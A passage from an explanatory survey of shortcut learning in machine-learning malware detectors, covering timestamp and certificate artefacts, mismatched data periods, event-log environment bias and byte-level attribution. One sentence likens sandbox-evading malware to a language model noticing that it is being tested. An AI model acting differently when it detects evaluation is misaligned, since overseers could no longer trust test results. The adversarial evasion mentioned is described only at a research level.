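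*Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, includes the missing step, though for a different task. Rietveldt converted programs into greyscale images, with one pixel per byte, and trained image-recognition networks to sort them into 14 classes. He used an attribution method to mark the sections of each file that seemed to matter, then covered those sections with random noise and compared the drop in performance with the drop from covering random regions of the same size. When a packer had obscured the main code section, the networks relied more on sections the packer had left alone. The programs were synthetic and had their harmful code removed, so the result may not carry over to real malware, but it fits the pattern of a model relying on whatever remains readable.

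### Is a certificate an artefact?

Mohammed and Zhang class certificate bytes as artefacts, along with compiler traces and packing. They were asking whether the models had learned what programs do, and by that standard the label is correct, because a signature identifies a publisher and doesn't describe behaviour. Whether certificate bytes are also a shortcut depends on how well they would hold up under new conditions. Unlike compiler traces, signatures may have a stable connection with malice, because a publisher normally has to prove its identity to get a certificate from a recognised authority, and most malware authors would rather avoid that. Human analysts look at signatures for the same reason.

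Aghakhani and colleagues considered trusting signed files as a way to solve the packing problem, but advised against it because the malware LockerGoga, Stuxnet and Flame all got past defences with valid signatures. Given these cases, a detector could reasonably treat a signature as one piece of evidence among several.

The models in these experiments, however, used a cruder feature, a column that records a run of six bytes. Windows can check whether a signature is valid, whether it matches the file, and whether the authority has since revoked the certificate, but the column has the same value for a valid signature, a revoked one and a broken one. Malware authors can also imitate any feature of this kind.

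Some of the sequences are even harder to defend. One that ranked first in several of the XGBoost runs, including one with only packed files, contains the letters "US". In the standard encoding for certificates, those bytes give the country in an address as the United States. An analyst has a reason to trust signed software more than unsigned software, but hardly anyone would argue that an American address in the certificate makes a program safer. A model trained mostly on software from American publishers can't distinguish the signature from the address, and an auditor who labels both "certificate" won't notice which one the model uses.

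## Timestamps: a detector that learns when a file was made

A model can use a file's age to separate malware from benign software in two ways. It can read the compile timestamp in a PE file's header and learn which dates go with malware. If the malware and benign programs in a dataset were collected in different periods, it can also infer age from other signs, because programs from different years call different system functions and come from different compilers. Overwriting the timestamp in every file would stop the model from reading the date but would hardly affect its use of these other signs.

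The best evidence on mismatched periods comes from Android, because an archive called AndroZoo holds millions of apps from more than a decade.

### Old malware and new benign apps

Researchers can easily end up with malware and benign apps from different periods by accident, because few people update a malware collection after releasing it, while anyone can download current benign apps from Google Play. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) lists six published detectors whose developers combined older malware with newer benign apps. One of them, DroidDeep, reached 99.5% accuracy on malware from 2011 to 2017 and benign apps from 2020.

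To find out what such detectors learn, Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign apps from AndroZoo for each year from 2010 to 2020. They rebuilt three published detectors and trained each on five selections of these apps. In three selections both classes covered the same years. In the other two, one class came from 2010–2012 and the other from 2018–2020.

Each detector needed its own attribution method. Drebin, a linear model, scores an app by adding up one weight for each feature it finds, such as a permission, function call or web address, so each weight is exactly that feature's contribution to the score. XMal, a neural network with only 154 input features, computes an "attention" weight for each, and Liu and colleagues used these weights as attributions. For the third detector, which comes in several versions, they used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the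 detector's behaviour around a single app.

They then checked the high-ranking features against Google's developer documentation, which records when Google added, deprecated or removed each Android function. This let them call a feature time-specific without relying on anyone's opinion about what malware does. For Drebin, the table gives the share of test apps whose ten most important features include at least one later addition to Android.

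| Malware from | Benign apps from | Malware with an added feature in its top ten | Benign apps with an added feature in their top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 33% | 49% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 14% | 11% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 48% | 67% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 93% | 10% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 18% | 90% |

In the two mismatched selections, the added features are associated with whichever class is newer. One of them is an advertising component that Google introduced in 2013. When the benign apps were newer, it was among Drebin's strongest signs of a benign app, with an average importance of 0.92. When the malware was newer, the component became a sign of malware, with an importance of 0.59.

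The function getDeviceId, which returns a phone's unique identifier, is a more troubling case. Google deprecated it in 2017, and Drebin treated it as a sign of whichever class had the older apps, malware or benign. Earlier work on Drebin and XMal had named it as a key sign of malware, and an expert reading a list of top features would very likely have agreed, since spyware needs to know whose phone it is on.

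The figures for removed features are weaker evidence. When the malware was old and the benign apps were new, 84% of the malware had a removed or deprecated feature among its top ten. But the share was 90% when both classes came from 2018–2020, so the 84% alone doesn't show that the detector relied on the age difference.

Liu and colleagues also swapped the periods. When they trained Drebin on old malware and new benign apps, its accuracy was 99.27% on test apps from the same periods, but 14% on new malware and old benign apps. A model trained on new malware and old benign apps got 10% right on old malware and new benign apps. As in the experiment with "good" and "bad" packers, the accuracies after the swap are far below the 50% that guessing would give.

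The model with 14% accuracy had learned to treat old apps as malicious. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught about 5% of the new malware and flagged about 77% of the old benign apps. Malware changed a good deal between 2012 and 2018, so a detector trained on old malware would miss much of the new malware even without a shortcut, but that change can't explain the errors on benign apps.

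Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the mismatch, pairing malware from 2010 with benign apps from each year up to 2020 in turn. Scores tended to rise as the gap widened, whether malware made up a fifth, half or four fifths of the data.

Deleting the time-specific features would not have solved the problem. When the malware came from 2010 and the benign apps from 2020, three of Drebin's ten most important benign features were documented additions to Android. The other seven weren't documented additions, but they were also important only when the benign apps were recent. XMal's scores also depended on the mismatch in dates, even though its developers had cut its inputs to 154. Liu and colleagues conclude that feature selection can't remove this bias.

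### Testing in order of time

If the bias is in the choice of files, the remedy is to choose them differently. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, extend a method from 2019 that sets three rules for a fair test:

1. Every file in the training set must be older than every file in the test set.
2. Within each stretch of the test period, malware and benign files must come from the same time window. The same should hold for the training set.
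3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in actual use, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android apps.

Mismatched periods break the second rule. The first rule prevents a different error. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts members of each family in both the training and test sets, so the detector is tested on relatives of malware it was trained on.

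Kan and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malware caught) in their harmonic mean. They compute it separately for each month of the test period and summarise the results as the area under time (AUT):

$$\mathrm{AUT}(F_1,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_1(k+1)+F_1(k)}{2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of months and $F_1(k)$ is the score in month $k$. Each term averages two neighbouring months, so the result is the average height of the performance curve. A detector that makes no mistakes gets 1.

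They applied this to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. With apps from all years mixed at random, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following 48 months, its AUT was 0.50. DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same input features, had an F1 score of 0.84 in the first test and an AUT of 0.49 in the second.

This drop doesn't measure how much the detectors relied on shortcuts, because new malware families would also lower the performance of a detector that used none. A time-ordered test gives a more realistic estimate of how a detector will do next year, but separating the effect of shortcuts from that of new families requires something like Liu and colleagues' swap.

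Liu and colleagues found that mismatched periods raised scores to 99%, but in one of Kan and colleagues' comparisons they lowered Drebin's F1 score to 0.30, from 0.47 when the periods matched. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' test apps had the same mismatch as their training apps, so the shortcut kept working. In Kan and colleagues' comparison, the test malware was newer than the training malware, so a rule based on age would no longer have worked. A low score therefore does not guarantee that the periods matched.

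### What a time-ordered test still misses

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both follow all three rules and cover 2014 to 2018. Five detectors did consistently better on APIGraph. Drebin's AUT over several one-year tests averaged 0.86 on APIGraph and 0.70 on Transcendent.

Part of the trouble is the date researchers use to order the apps. An Android app contains a creation date, but the app's author can change that date, and Google's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also keeps resurfacing. Chow and colleagues applied the same sampling rules to the AndroZoo archive as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, selecting apps with creation dates from 2014 to 2018. The two samples contained different mixtures of malware families.

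The date someone first submitted an app to VirusTotal is harder to forge, but it is a poor guide to when the app became available to users. For malware that appeared on Google Play in 2023, submission dates tracked publication dates no better than random later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the store's publication date instead.

The choice of year can also change which detector scores higher. On Transcendent, when both detectors were trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2017, Drebin scored 0.79 and DeepDrebin scored 0.52. A year later, Drebin scored 0.64 and DeepDrebin scored 0.82.

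Even with perfect dates, the malware and benign apps can come from different sources. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other stores, and got an F1 score of 0.90 on a test set of the same composition. When they swapped the stores, the score was 0.08. Arp and colleagues had demonstrated this shortcut with Chinese app markets, and none of the three rules excludes it. In the literature that Chow and colleagues surveyed, 95% of the datasets broke at least three of their recommendations.

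In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) controlled for the known problems all at once. They took both malicious and benign apps from Google Play, removed duplicates and apps with doubtful labels, trained on two years at a time and tested on the next two. Across ten splits, F1 scores for six leading tools ranged from 65.1% to 93.5%, depending mainly on the period.

They also built a deliberately bad detector that looks only at an app's package name, the identifier its developer chooses. It did about as well as the leading tools and sometimes better. A package name can be informative because it can reveal who made an app, but a malware author can easily change it. The result shows that the other tools could have got their scores from equally superficial features, even on data free of the best-known biases, though it doesn't prove that they did.

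### The date in the header

Windows classifiers often get the date directly, because EMBER and its successors include the compile timestamp as a separate feature. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared this timestamp with the date of first submission to VirusTotal for 2,884,868 files from EMBER2024. The median gap was 203.5 days for benign files and 3,157.3 days (more than eight and a half years) for malicious ones.

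A long gap doesn't prove that a date is false. VirusTotal receives a file only when somebody submits it, and Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any such service. But in both classes, about one file in twenty has an impossible gap of 54 years or more. The timestamp field counts seconds from the start of 1970, so a file with a zero in that field appears to date from then.

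Raff and Kapoor call a date "obviously bad" if it is zero, is more than a day after the file was first seen, falls before 1995 or after 2029, or is shared, to the second, by at least 1,000 files. By this rule, 24.2% of the benign training files and 45.4% of the malicious ones have bad dates. Multiplying these rates by the published breakdown gives the share of all files with each kind of bad date. A file can appear in several rows.

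| | Benign, training | Malicious, training | Benign, test | Malicious, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any obviously bad date | 24.2% | 45.4% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| Zero | 5.1% | 5.4% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| After first sighting | 11.8% | 6.4% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| Before 1995 | 8.5% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| Shared by 1,000 or more files | 10.3% | 39.1% | 16.8% | 41.9% |

Dates in the future are almost twice as common in benign files as in malware, even though they look like the clearest sign of tampering. Most of the excess of suspicious dates in malware comes from dates that many files share, and some of those may be correct. If a malware author compiles a program once and then uses a tool to produce thousands of slightly different copies, each copy can carry the correct date of the original build. Raff and Kapoor think genuine dates are unlikely to coincide so often, but they didn't test other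 cut-offs.

One way to test how much timestamps give away is to build a detector that uses only the date and measure how well it does. *Castles Built on Sand* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) recommends this kind of check for security datasets in general. Its one-rule model makes a single comparison, such as "is this number above 40?", and training finds the best feature and threshold. If this model does nearly as well as a complex one, the benchmark is too easy to show that the complex model has learned anything subtle.

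In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) applied one-rule models and another simple method to eleven malware datasets. Scores reached over 99%, and the gap between simple and complex models was only 5.6 percentage points. They conclude that a few features often dominate the classification, partly because some features vary too little in academic datasets.

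Flagging every file with an obviously bad date would be a much weaker rule, correct for about 61% of files in the balanced training set and 58% in the test set. The exact date is more informative than this rule, but EMBER2024's near-perfect benchmark model must be using a great deal of other information too. Raff and Kapoor didn't retrain a malware detector without the date, so their figures show that the correlation exists, but not that detectors depend on it.

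### Is the date spurious?

According to Raff and Kapoor, MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, lists more than a dozen groups and over forty malware families that alter timestamps. Some of these cases involve file-system dates, as when one group changed the dates of a web shell, which is typically a script with no PE header. But the spyware InvisiMole set its compile timestamp to zero, and other attackers falsified theirs to hide when they had built their tools. A true date helps investigators link samples and work out how long a campaign has run.

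Tampering with compile dates has become more common over time. An early post on Hexacorn, a malware analysis blog, called the compile date very useful to investigators because altering it was "still not a very common practice". Hexacorn's later *3M samples*, which examined three million files, found traces of tampering in many samples from 2015 and 2016, and the blog's author no longer considered the date reliable. Many other samples were built with Delphi, a programming tool that writes wrong dates by itself.

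Honest developers also produce odd dates. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code should get an identical file, so that others can check that nobody has added anything to it. Recording the real build time would make each copy different, so the tools put another value in the timestamp field. A company may also compile its software on a virtual machine whose clock returns to the same old setting each time the machine is restored from a saved state.

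So a false date can come from an attacker, a careful developer or an old tool, and the proportions change over time. In the EMBER2024 training files, a date of zero was slightly more common in malware, but in the test files, from the following twelve weeks, it was more common in benign software. What an old date suggests also depends on the dataset. In BODMAS, the benign files go back much further than the malware, so a model could learn that old files are harmless. In EMBER2024, an old date points towards malware.

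The raw date is therefore a shortcut, because nobody can expect its connection with malice to last. A contradiction between two dates, such as a program apparently compiled after it was signed, is easier to defend as evidence, but it would still need checking against current benign software before anyone relied on it.

### What deleting the date achieves

The obvious repair is to remove the compile timestamp column. Raff and Kapoor did this for a different purpose, then trained boosted trees on the other 2,567 columns to predict whether the missing date lay within 30 days of the first sighting. Their results show how much information about the date remains in those columns.

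Without the date, the model had an AUC of 0.9705 on the test files, which measures how well it ranks files dated within 30 days above the rest. Only 22% of the test files have such a date, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. Restoring the date raised the AUC only to 0.9756, and when the limit was 60 or 90 days, the model without the date had a marginally higher AUC. The date made more difference to the final yes-or-no decisions. For a limit of 180 days, it raised the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.94.

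Part of the explanation is that Raff and Kapoor had deleted the compile timestamp column but not all copies of its content. They say they kept other timing fields because these also contain separate, useful information. One is the time the publisher signed the file, and another is the difference between the signing time and the compile timestamp. If both columns use the same signing time, subtracting one from the other recovers the deleted date for any signed file. The model can detect a bad date even without the subtraction, because a signed file whose compile timestamp is zero has a difference of about half a century.

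These columns also stood out when Raff and Kapoor trained a model to recognise obviously bad dates, again without the timestamp column. The model reached an AUC of 0.994. They computed SHAP values for all 539,869 test files and compared each feature's average contribution in malicious and benign files. The column for signing time minus compile time had the largest difference, and signing time had the fourth largest.

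The model in this analysis predicted bad dates, so its SHAP values don't explain malware detection. A positive value means that a feature made a bad date seem more likely. On average, the signing-time difference pushed benign files towards "bad date" and malicious files away from it. Most other prominent features pushed malware more strongly towards "bad date" than benign files, but malware has more bad dates, so any model that predicts them well will tend to give it higher scores.

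The rest of the ranking suggests how a model might recognise bad dates in unsigned files. Prominent features include the size of the debug directory, the version of the linker (the tool that assembles the finished program), the number of entries in the Rich header and several hashed import columns. The linker version gives the earliest possible date for a program. The debug directory can contain the marker of a reproducible build, which may be why its size was the second most important difference. Raff and Kapoor suspect that all of these features are traces of the tools and habits of the people who built the files, since the date can be changed without changing any of them.

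The remaining columns held only partial information about time. None of the models could sort the files by when VirusTotal first saw them, and the best rank correlation was 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect order. One model that predicted the date of first sighting placed over 90% of the test files within the training period, although nearly all of them came later. But the whole collection covers only about 15 months. A model that can't tell September from November may still be able to tell 2012 from 2020, which is all it needs when the collection periods are as far apart as in the Android experiments.

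Raff and Kapoor also checked whether their bad-date model was just detecting malware. They ran the original EMBER2024 detectors on the same files and compared the malware scores with each feature group's contribution to the bad-date score. The correlations varied widely, and for all but one group the range included zero. This makes it unlikely that the model was just detecting malware, but it doesn't show how much the original detectors use the date.

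Deleting a suspect column does help somewhat, because an attacker can no longer change the verdict on an unsigned file by editing those four bytes alone. It can also improve performance on new data if the model had relied on the column's exact value. D'hooge and colleagues report that single features in UNSW-NB15, a network security dataset, had reached an AUC above 0.85. Removing the columns they considered contaminated made the dataset harder, but not by much, since the best remaining feature still reached 0.781 with one comparison.

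Deleting the timestamp can't establish that the model has stopped using the information it carried. An audit of the repaired model will assign the timestamp no importance because the column is gone, but its former importance may now be spread over many proxies. One practical check, which Raff and Kapoor used, is to train a second model to predict the deleted feature from the remaining ones. A high AUC means that proxies are available. To find out whether the detector uses them, an auditor still has to change the data, for example by retraining on malware and benign files from the same months and testing with the periods swapped. If the malware and benign files come from different years, removing the timestamp doesn't remove the cause of the shortcut, and the dataset needs different files.

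## Event logs: an audit that led to the data being collected again

Researchers who find a shortcut in a malware dataset often can't replace the data, because somebody else collected it years earlier. Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues recorded their own data for *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI* (2023), so when an attribution method made them suspicious of it, they could record it again, retrain the model and measure the effect on accuracy.

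Gwak and colleagues' detectors judge a program by what it does when it runs. Event Tracing for Windows, the logging system built into Windows, can write an entry whenever a program opens a file, reads a setting, starts a thread or sends data over the network. Gwak and colleagues counted how often each type of event occurred in the log of a program and any processes it started. This gave them about 70 counts per program, with names such as "read" and "query value key". They trained a random forest on these counts and explained its decisions with a version of SHAP designed for decision trees.

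The first dataset consisted of logs from 700 malicious Windows programs and 699 benign ones, including Word, PowerPoint and Chrome. The malware ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with a fake network so it couldn't do damage. The benign programs ran on ordinary physical machines. The second came from 148 malicious and 148 benign scripts for PowerShell, the Windows language for automating tasks.

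### Programs that never opened a file

The model was 100% accurate on the first version of the Windows programs dataset. The SHAP values, averaged over the dataset, ranked file events and registry events highest (the registry is the database where Windows keeps its settings). This ranking looked reasonable because malware often tampers with both. But the plots for individual benign programs showed that every benign sample had a count of zero for every file and registry feature, and that these zeros were the main reason the model classified it as benign. Word can't start without opening files and reading settings, so the logs had to be wrong.

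The researchers found that process and thread events made up about half of the log entries for many benign programs. A very high number of one such event, "thread work on behalf update", can mean that other events are missing. Windows collects events in memory buffers before writing them to a file or passing them to another program, and according to Microsoft, events can be lost if they arrive faster than the buffers empty. The problem was most noticeable with large applications. Because the two classes did not lose events equally, the model could learn that a log without file activity meant a harmless program, whereas equal losses would mostly have added noise.

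To reduce the losses, Gwak and colleagues sent the events to a database instead of writing them to disk, and logged only the program of interest and processes that started after it. They then recorded the benign programs again. Some events still went missing, but the retrained model reached 99.6% accuracy with only its 11 most important features.

That score does not prove that the second model was sound. The malware still came from a virtual machine and the benign programs from physical ones, and the researchers had already seen that the two were easy to tell apart. File paths from the virtual machine always contained "HarddiskVolume2", while those from the physical machines contained "HarddiskVolume3". Gwak and colleagues had therefore removed file names and memory addresses before training and kept only the event types. As with the deleted timestamps, proxies for the removed information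 could remain. The 11 features also included all four that later revealed the recording environment in the PowerShell dataset. The repair reduced *logging bias*, a distortion affecting which events are logged, but it may well have left *environment bias*, a difference between the machines on which the two classes ran.

The lost events could also have been found without SHAP. Windows counts the events lost in each logging session, and a simple table of average counts for each class would have shown the zeros. Gwak and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of other tools could find some of the same problems, but argue that this becomes less efficient with larger datasets.

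### Four file operations that gave away the machine

The first PowerShell model was also 100% accurate. Four file operations dominated its SHAP ranking: reading a file's extended attributes ("queryea"), sending a control request to the file system ("fsctl"), checking a file's security information ("query security") and creating a file ("name create"). All four counts were consistently high for benign scripts and low for malicious ones. On average, benign scripts read extended attributes more than fifty times as often as malicious ones, and the scripts' purposes do not easily explain that difference.

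The researchers suspected the environments where they had recorded the logs, so they recorded both classes again in a single environment. The table gives the average counts per script.

| Operation | Benign, before | Malicious, before | Benign, after | Malicious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queryea | 78.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| fsctl | 235 | 23.4 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| query security | 293 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
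| name create | 244 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 151 |

Judging by the averages and standard deviations, a cut-off of about 30 "queryea" events would have separated nearly all the benign scripts from the malicious ones in the original data. After the data were collected again, the two averages differed by only 2, with standard deviations of 16 and 17. Most of the change was in the benign scripts, whose counts for all four operations fell close to the malicious scripts' original level. Their high counts had evidently come from the recording conditions, not from the scripts.

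"Name create" is an exception. It was much more frequent in benign scripts in the original data, but almost three times as frequent in malicious scripts in the new data. With about 148 scripts in each class, that difference is too large to be chance. It could reflect real behaviour, since some malicious scripts may well create more files. If so, the original mismatch between environments would have hidden it.

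When both classes are recorded on one machine, a model can no longer use the machine to tell them apart, but it can still learn thresholds that hold only on that machine. Gwak and colleagues therefore recorded both classes again in several environments. The model's accuracy was now 85%, and they found no feature with a large, consistent difference between the classes.

This audit was possible partly because the features were few and had names that someone who knows Windows could understand. Mohammed and Zhang had to search actual files to find out what their byte sequences were. SHAP highlighted the features, but a person had to recognize that the pattern was implausible. The team could then test the suspicion by running the same programs again under different conditions. They did not try the simple test of running the old PowerShell model on the new logs. Benign scripts now had the low counts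 that the old model associated with malware, so it would probably have flagged most of them, which would have been direct evidence of spurious reliance.

### Why a lower score can be an improvement

Gwak and colleagues had measured the 100% on logs with the same mismatch as the training logs, so a model that only recognised the machine would have scored well. The 85% is probably a better measure of how well the model tells malicious scripts from benign ones. Testing whether the new model also works better on other people's computers would require data from those computers.

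*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a similar cycle for network attacks and includes such a test. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues trained four models on university campus traffic to detect attempts to guess passwords, and tested them on traffic from commercial cloud services. After each round they used Trustee, the surrogate-tree tool, to look for shortcuts, then collected new campus data.

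| Training data | F1 score on campus | F1 score in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.56–0.66 |
| First recollection | 0.97–1.0 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Second recollection | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The original models relied almost entirely on a counter in each packet that drops by one at each router. Almost all the benign traffic had the same value because the campus network has a flat structure. When the researchers collected the data again with a more varied set of machines, the models switched to another shortcut, the limit on incoming data given in the server's first reply. The researchers then collected the data once more, making the attack tool open a new connection for every guess and adding more varied benign traffic. The scores on campus fell, but all four models now worked well in the cloud.

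Deleting the suspect column, the server's data limit, was less dependable. Without it, the two neural networks trained on the first re-collected dataset scored 0.91 and 0.89 in the cloud, but the two tree-based models scored only 0.58 and 0.63. Doubling the original dataset without changing the collection method left all four models scoring between 0.51 and 0.57.

The cloud test wasn't completely independent, because Beltiukov and colleagues looked at its results between rounds and took the poor scores as evidence that a shortcut remained. When they re-collected the data for the second time, they also changed the attack, so removing the shortcut may not account for the whole gain. Still, the campus scores alone would have made the final models look worse than the original ones.

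### What else could have lowered the score

Without an outside test, the fall from 100% to 85% could have several causes other than the loss of a shortcut. For example, the task may have become harder, because the several-environments round added variation between machines that a model trained on so few scripts may not have learned to ignore. Gwak and colleagues give the accuracy for that round but not for the single-environment round before it, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from this variation and how much from removing the mismatch.

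The small sample also makes the figure imprecise. If the test set was a fifth of the data, a common choice, it had about 59 scripts, and 85% corresponds to nine errors. The margin of error would then be about nine percentage points in either direction, which is too small to explain a fall from 100% but large enough to leave it unclear how good the repaired model is.

A program may also behave differently when it is recorded again. Malware may stop working when the server it contacts has shut down, and some scripts need particular software or input from a user. In *Graphite*, a larger follow-up by much of the same team, Wakodikar, Gwak and colleagues (2026) started with 949 malicious and 1,152 benign PowerShell scripts. They kept 690 and 771 after excluding those that failed to run or couldn't complete their main functions. Failed scripts can leave similar logs whether they are malicious or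 benign, so including them would lower a model's accuracy even if the model had no shortcut.

Wakodikar and colleagues recorded both classes on the same virtual machine configuration. A random forest that used only event counts, much like the earlier model, classified 78.4% of the test scripts correctly. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when they added sequences of four events, and to 87.7% when they tracked these sequences separately for each thread. These results make the original 100% even harder to believe, but they also show that event logs contain useful information about malicious scripts.

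Even these scores may be partly due to a shortcut. Scripts from the same website tend to share a writing style, so Wakodikar and colleagues gave the training and test sets similar proportions of scripts from each website. This prevents an uneven split, but it also means that the model is tested on websites whose scripts it saw in training. If some websites supplied mostly malicious scripts, the model could use traces of their style to identify malicious scripts. Testing it on websites left out of training would check for this.

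### More machines are not always enough

Gwak and colleagues recommend running malicious and benign samples in a diverse pool of environments. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer idea of how diverse that pool has to be. It compares logs from two commercial sandboxes, which are controlled systems for running suspicious programs, with about a million logs from customers' computers in more than 100 countries.

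Detectors trained and tested on sandbox logs caught about 95% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. On logs from real computers, the best sandbox-trained detectors caught about 17%. Training on both sandboxes raised the best result only to 17.5%, because the two sandboxes' logs resembled each other more than they resembled logs from real computers. Detectors trained on logs from real computers caught about 49%.

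Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 artefacts that were common in malware logs from one sandbox but didn't mark malware elsewhere. In one sandbox, for example, a file name connected with the Sogou web browser appeared in 9% of the samples, all of them malicious. It never appeared in the other sandbox, and on real computers it appeared only with benign programs.

A subtler shortcut was the length of the log. Much malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and stops early if it is, similar to how a language model may pick up on cues that it is being tested. A detector trained on sandbox logs therefore learns that very short logs suggest malware. This rule no longer works on real computers, where the malware doesn't stop early.

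But shortcuts account for only part of the fall from 95% to 17%. The real-world malware had got past the security company's earlier checks, so it was harder to detect than a typical sample. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to the real-world mix, one detector's catch rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, even though the environment stayed the same.

### Scripts with doubtful labels

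Gwak and colleagues also used SHAP to look for wrong labels. They examined individual scripts that the model had misclassified and checked whether the important features all pointed away from the given label. One "malicious" script only printed the sentence "My voice is my passport, verify me." Another cleared the computer's event logs with a single line of code. An attacker might do that to hide an intrusion, but administrators also delete old logs. The researchers removed such scripts from the training data.

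*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) explains that once a model has learned to reproduce a wrong label, checks based on its errors or its confidence don't reveal it. Gwak and colleagues' original models made no mistakes on their test data, so an audit that started from the models' mistakes would have flagged no labels there, however many were wrong.

Removing hard cases from a test set can also make a detector look better than it is. When Kaya and colleagues discarded test samples on which antivirus products disagreed, the catch rate of a detector trained on data from real computers rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. More than a quarter of the samples from real computers caused such disagreement, so a deployed detector would have to deal with them.

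Gwak and colleagues considered a third label, "ambiguous", but decided it would need too many examples. Kaya and colleagues tried labels between 0 and 1, depending on how many antivirus products had flagged a sample. This raised one detector's catch rate from 43.5% to 49.2% and another's from 49.5% to 50.6%. Even a better label has limits for the script that clears event logs, because the script can produce the same log entries whether an administrator or an intruder runs it, and the event counts don't show who ran it or why.

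## Raw bytes: attribution when the inputs have no names

Gwak and colleagues audited event counts with names such as "read", and even a column for a six-byte sequence means the same thing in every row. Some malware detectors have no columns and instead take in a file as a sequence of bytes, much as a language model takes in a sequence of tokens. Training determines which patterns matter. Attribution methods still work on such a network, but they return one score per byte. To interpret a high score for byte 70,412, somebody has to work out what that byte does in the file.

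### How MalConv reads a program

The best-known of these networks is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. It processes a file in five steps:

1. It takes the first two million bytes or so. If the file is shorter, a special padding symbol fills the remaining places, so there are 257 possible symbols: 256 byte values and the padding.
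2. It replaces each symbol with eight numbers learned in training, called an embedding. The raw byte values would be misleading, because bytes 80 and 81 needn't have similar meanings.
3. It cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 learned filters to each window.
4. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file. This makes the position of a pattern matter less, which is useful because the parts of a program can come in almost any order.
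5. It combines the 128 responses into one score.

Language models also start by looking up an embedding for each symbol, but a token is easier for a person to read than a byte. The byte 80, for example, is the letter P in text, an instruction to save a value in code, and a shade of colour in an icon.

Each filter keeps one window, so Raff and colleagues could look up which windows had produced a verdict and locate them with a parser, a program that splits a file into its official parts. In a sample of 224 files, the PE header contained 61% of the windows that pointed to malware and 58% of those that pointed to benign software. Code sections contained about 13% and 15%. Raff and colleagues found this encouraging because earlier models based on short byte sequences had obtained almost all their information from the header.

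### Two readings from 2019

In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that Anderson and Roth's team had trained to read 1 MB of each file. They averaged the eight attributions for each byte, then added up the results within each part of the file. The headers had more influence than any other part, though the code's influence was also large.

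Some of the attribution fell on the DOS header, a 64-byte relic at the start of every PE file. Windows uses only its first two bytes and the four that point to the PE header. Demetrio and colleagues therefore changed the other 58 bytes, using the network's gradient to choose the new values. The network then classified 52 of 60 malicious programs as benign.

This intervention shows that changing irrelevant bytes can reverse the network's classification. It is weaker evidence about what the network relies on in ordinary files, because the new values were chosen to cause a misclassification, and Demetrio and colleagues say that the original bytes are much the same in every Windows program.

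Coull and Gardner (2019), at the security company FireEye, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*. Their network reads only 100 KB but has five layers of filters to MalConv's one, and they trained versions of it on 7 to 16 million files. They scored bytes with a relative of integrated gradients that compares a file with randomly chosen real files instead of a blank one. They then joined neighbouring bytes whose scores had the same sign, added up the scores in each segment, and examined the segments with the largest totals in six files from well-known ransomware attacks.

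Several of these segments matched features an analyst would recognise. A checksum of zero and a missing entry for a digital signature both pointed to malware, and the names of certain imported functions also mattered. The strongest benign evidence was sometimes the Rich header, a block left by Microsoft's build tools, which is informative because much malware is built with other tools. The header's contents are encrypted and look random, so Coull and Gardner think the network detected its presence from the text that normally follows it.

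Coull and Gardner say their result differs from Demetrio and colleagues' because they used a deeper network and more training data. That may be right, but the two studies also used different attribution methods and different files, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Coull and Gardner also didn't test their interpretation by changing bytes.

Coull and Gardner call the learned features meaningful because they resemble the ones experts write by hand. But experts' features can be shortcuts too. Mohammed and Zhang cite the Rich header as proof that a feature is only a trace of the compiler, while Coull and Gardner present it as an impressive feature for the network to have learned. They disagree about whether a detector should use these bytes, though they agree about what the bytes are.

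### A share for each part of the file

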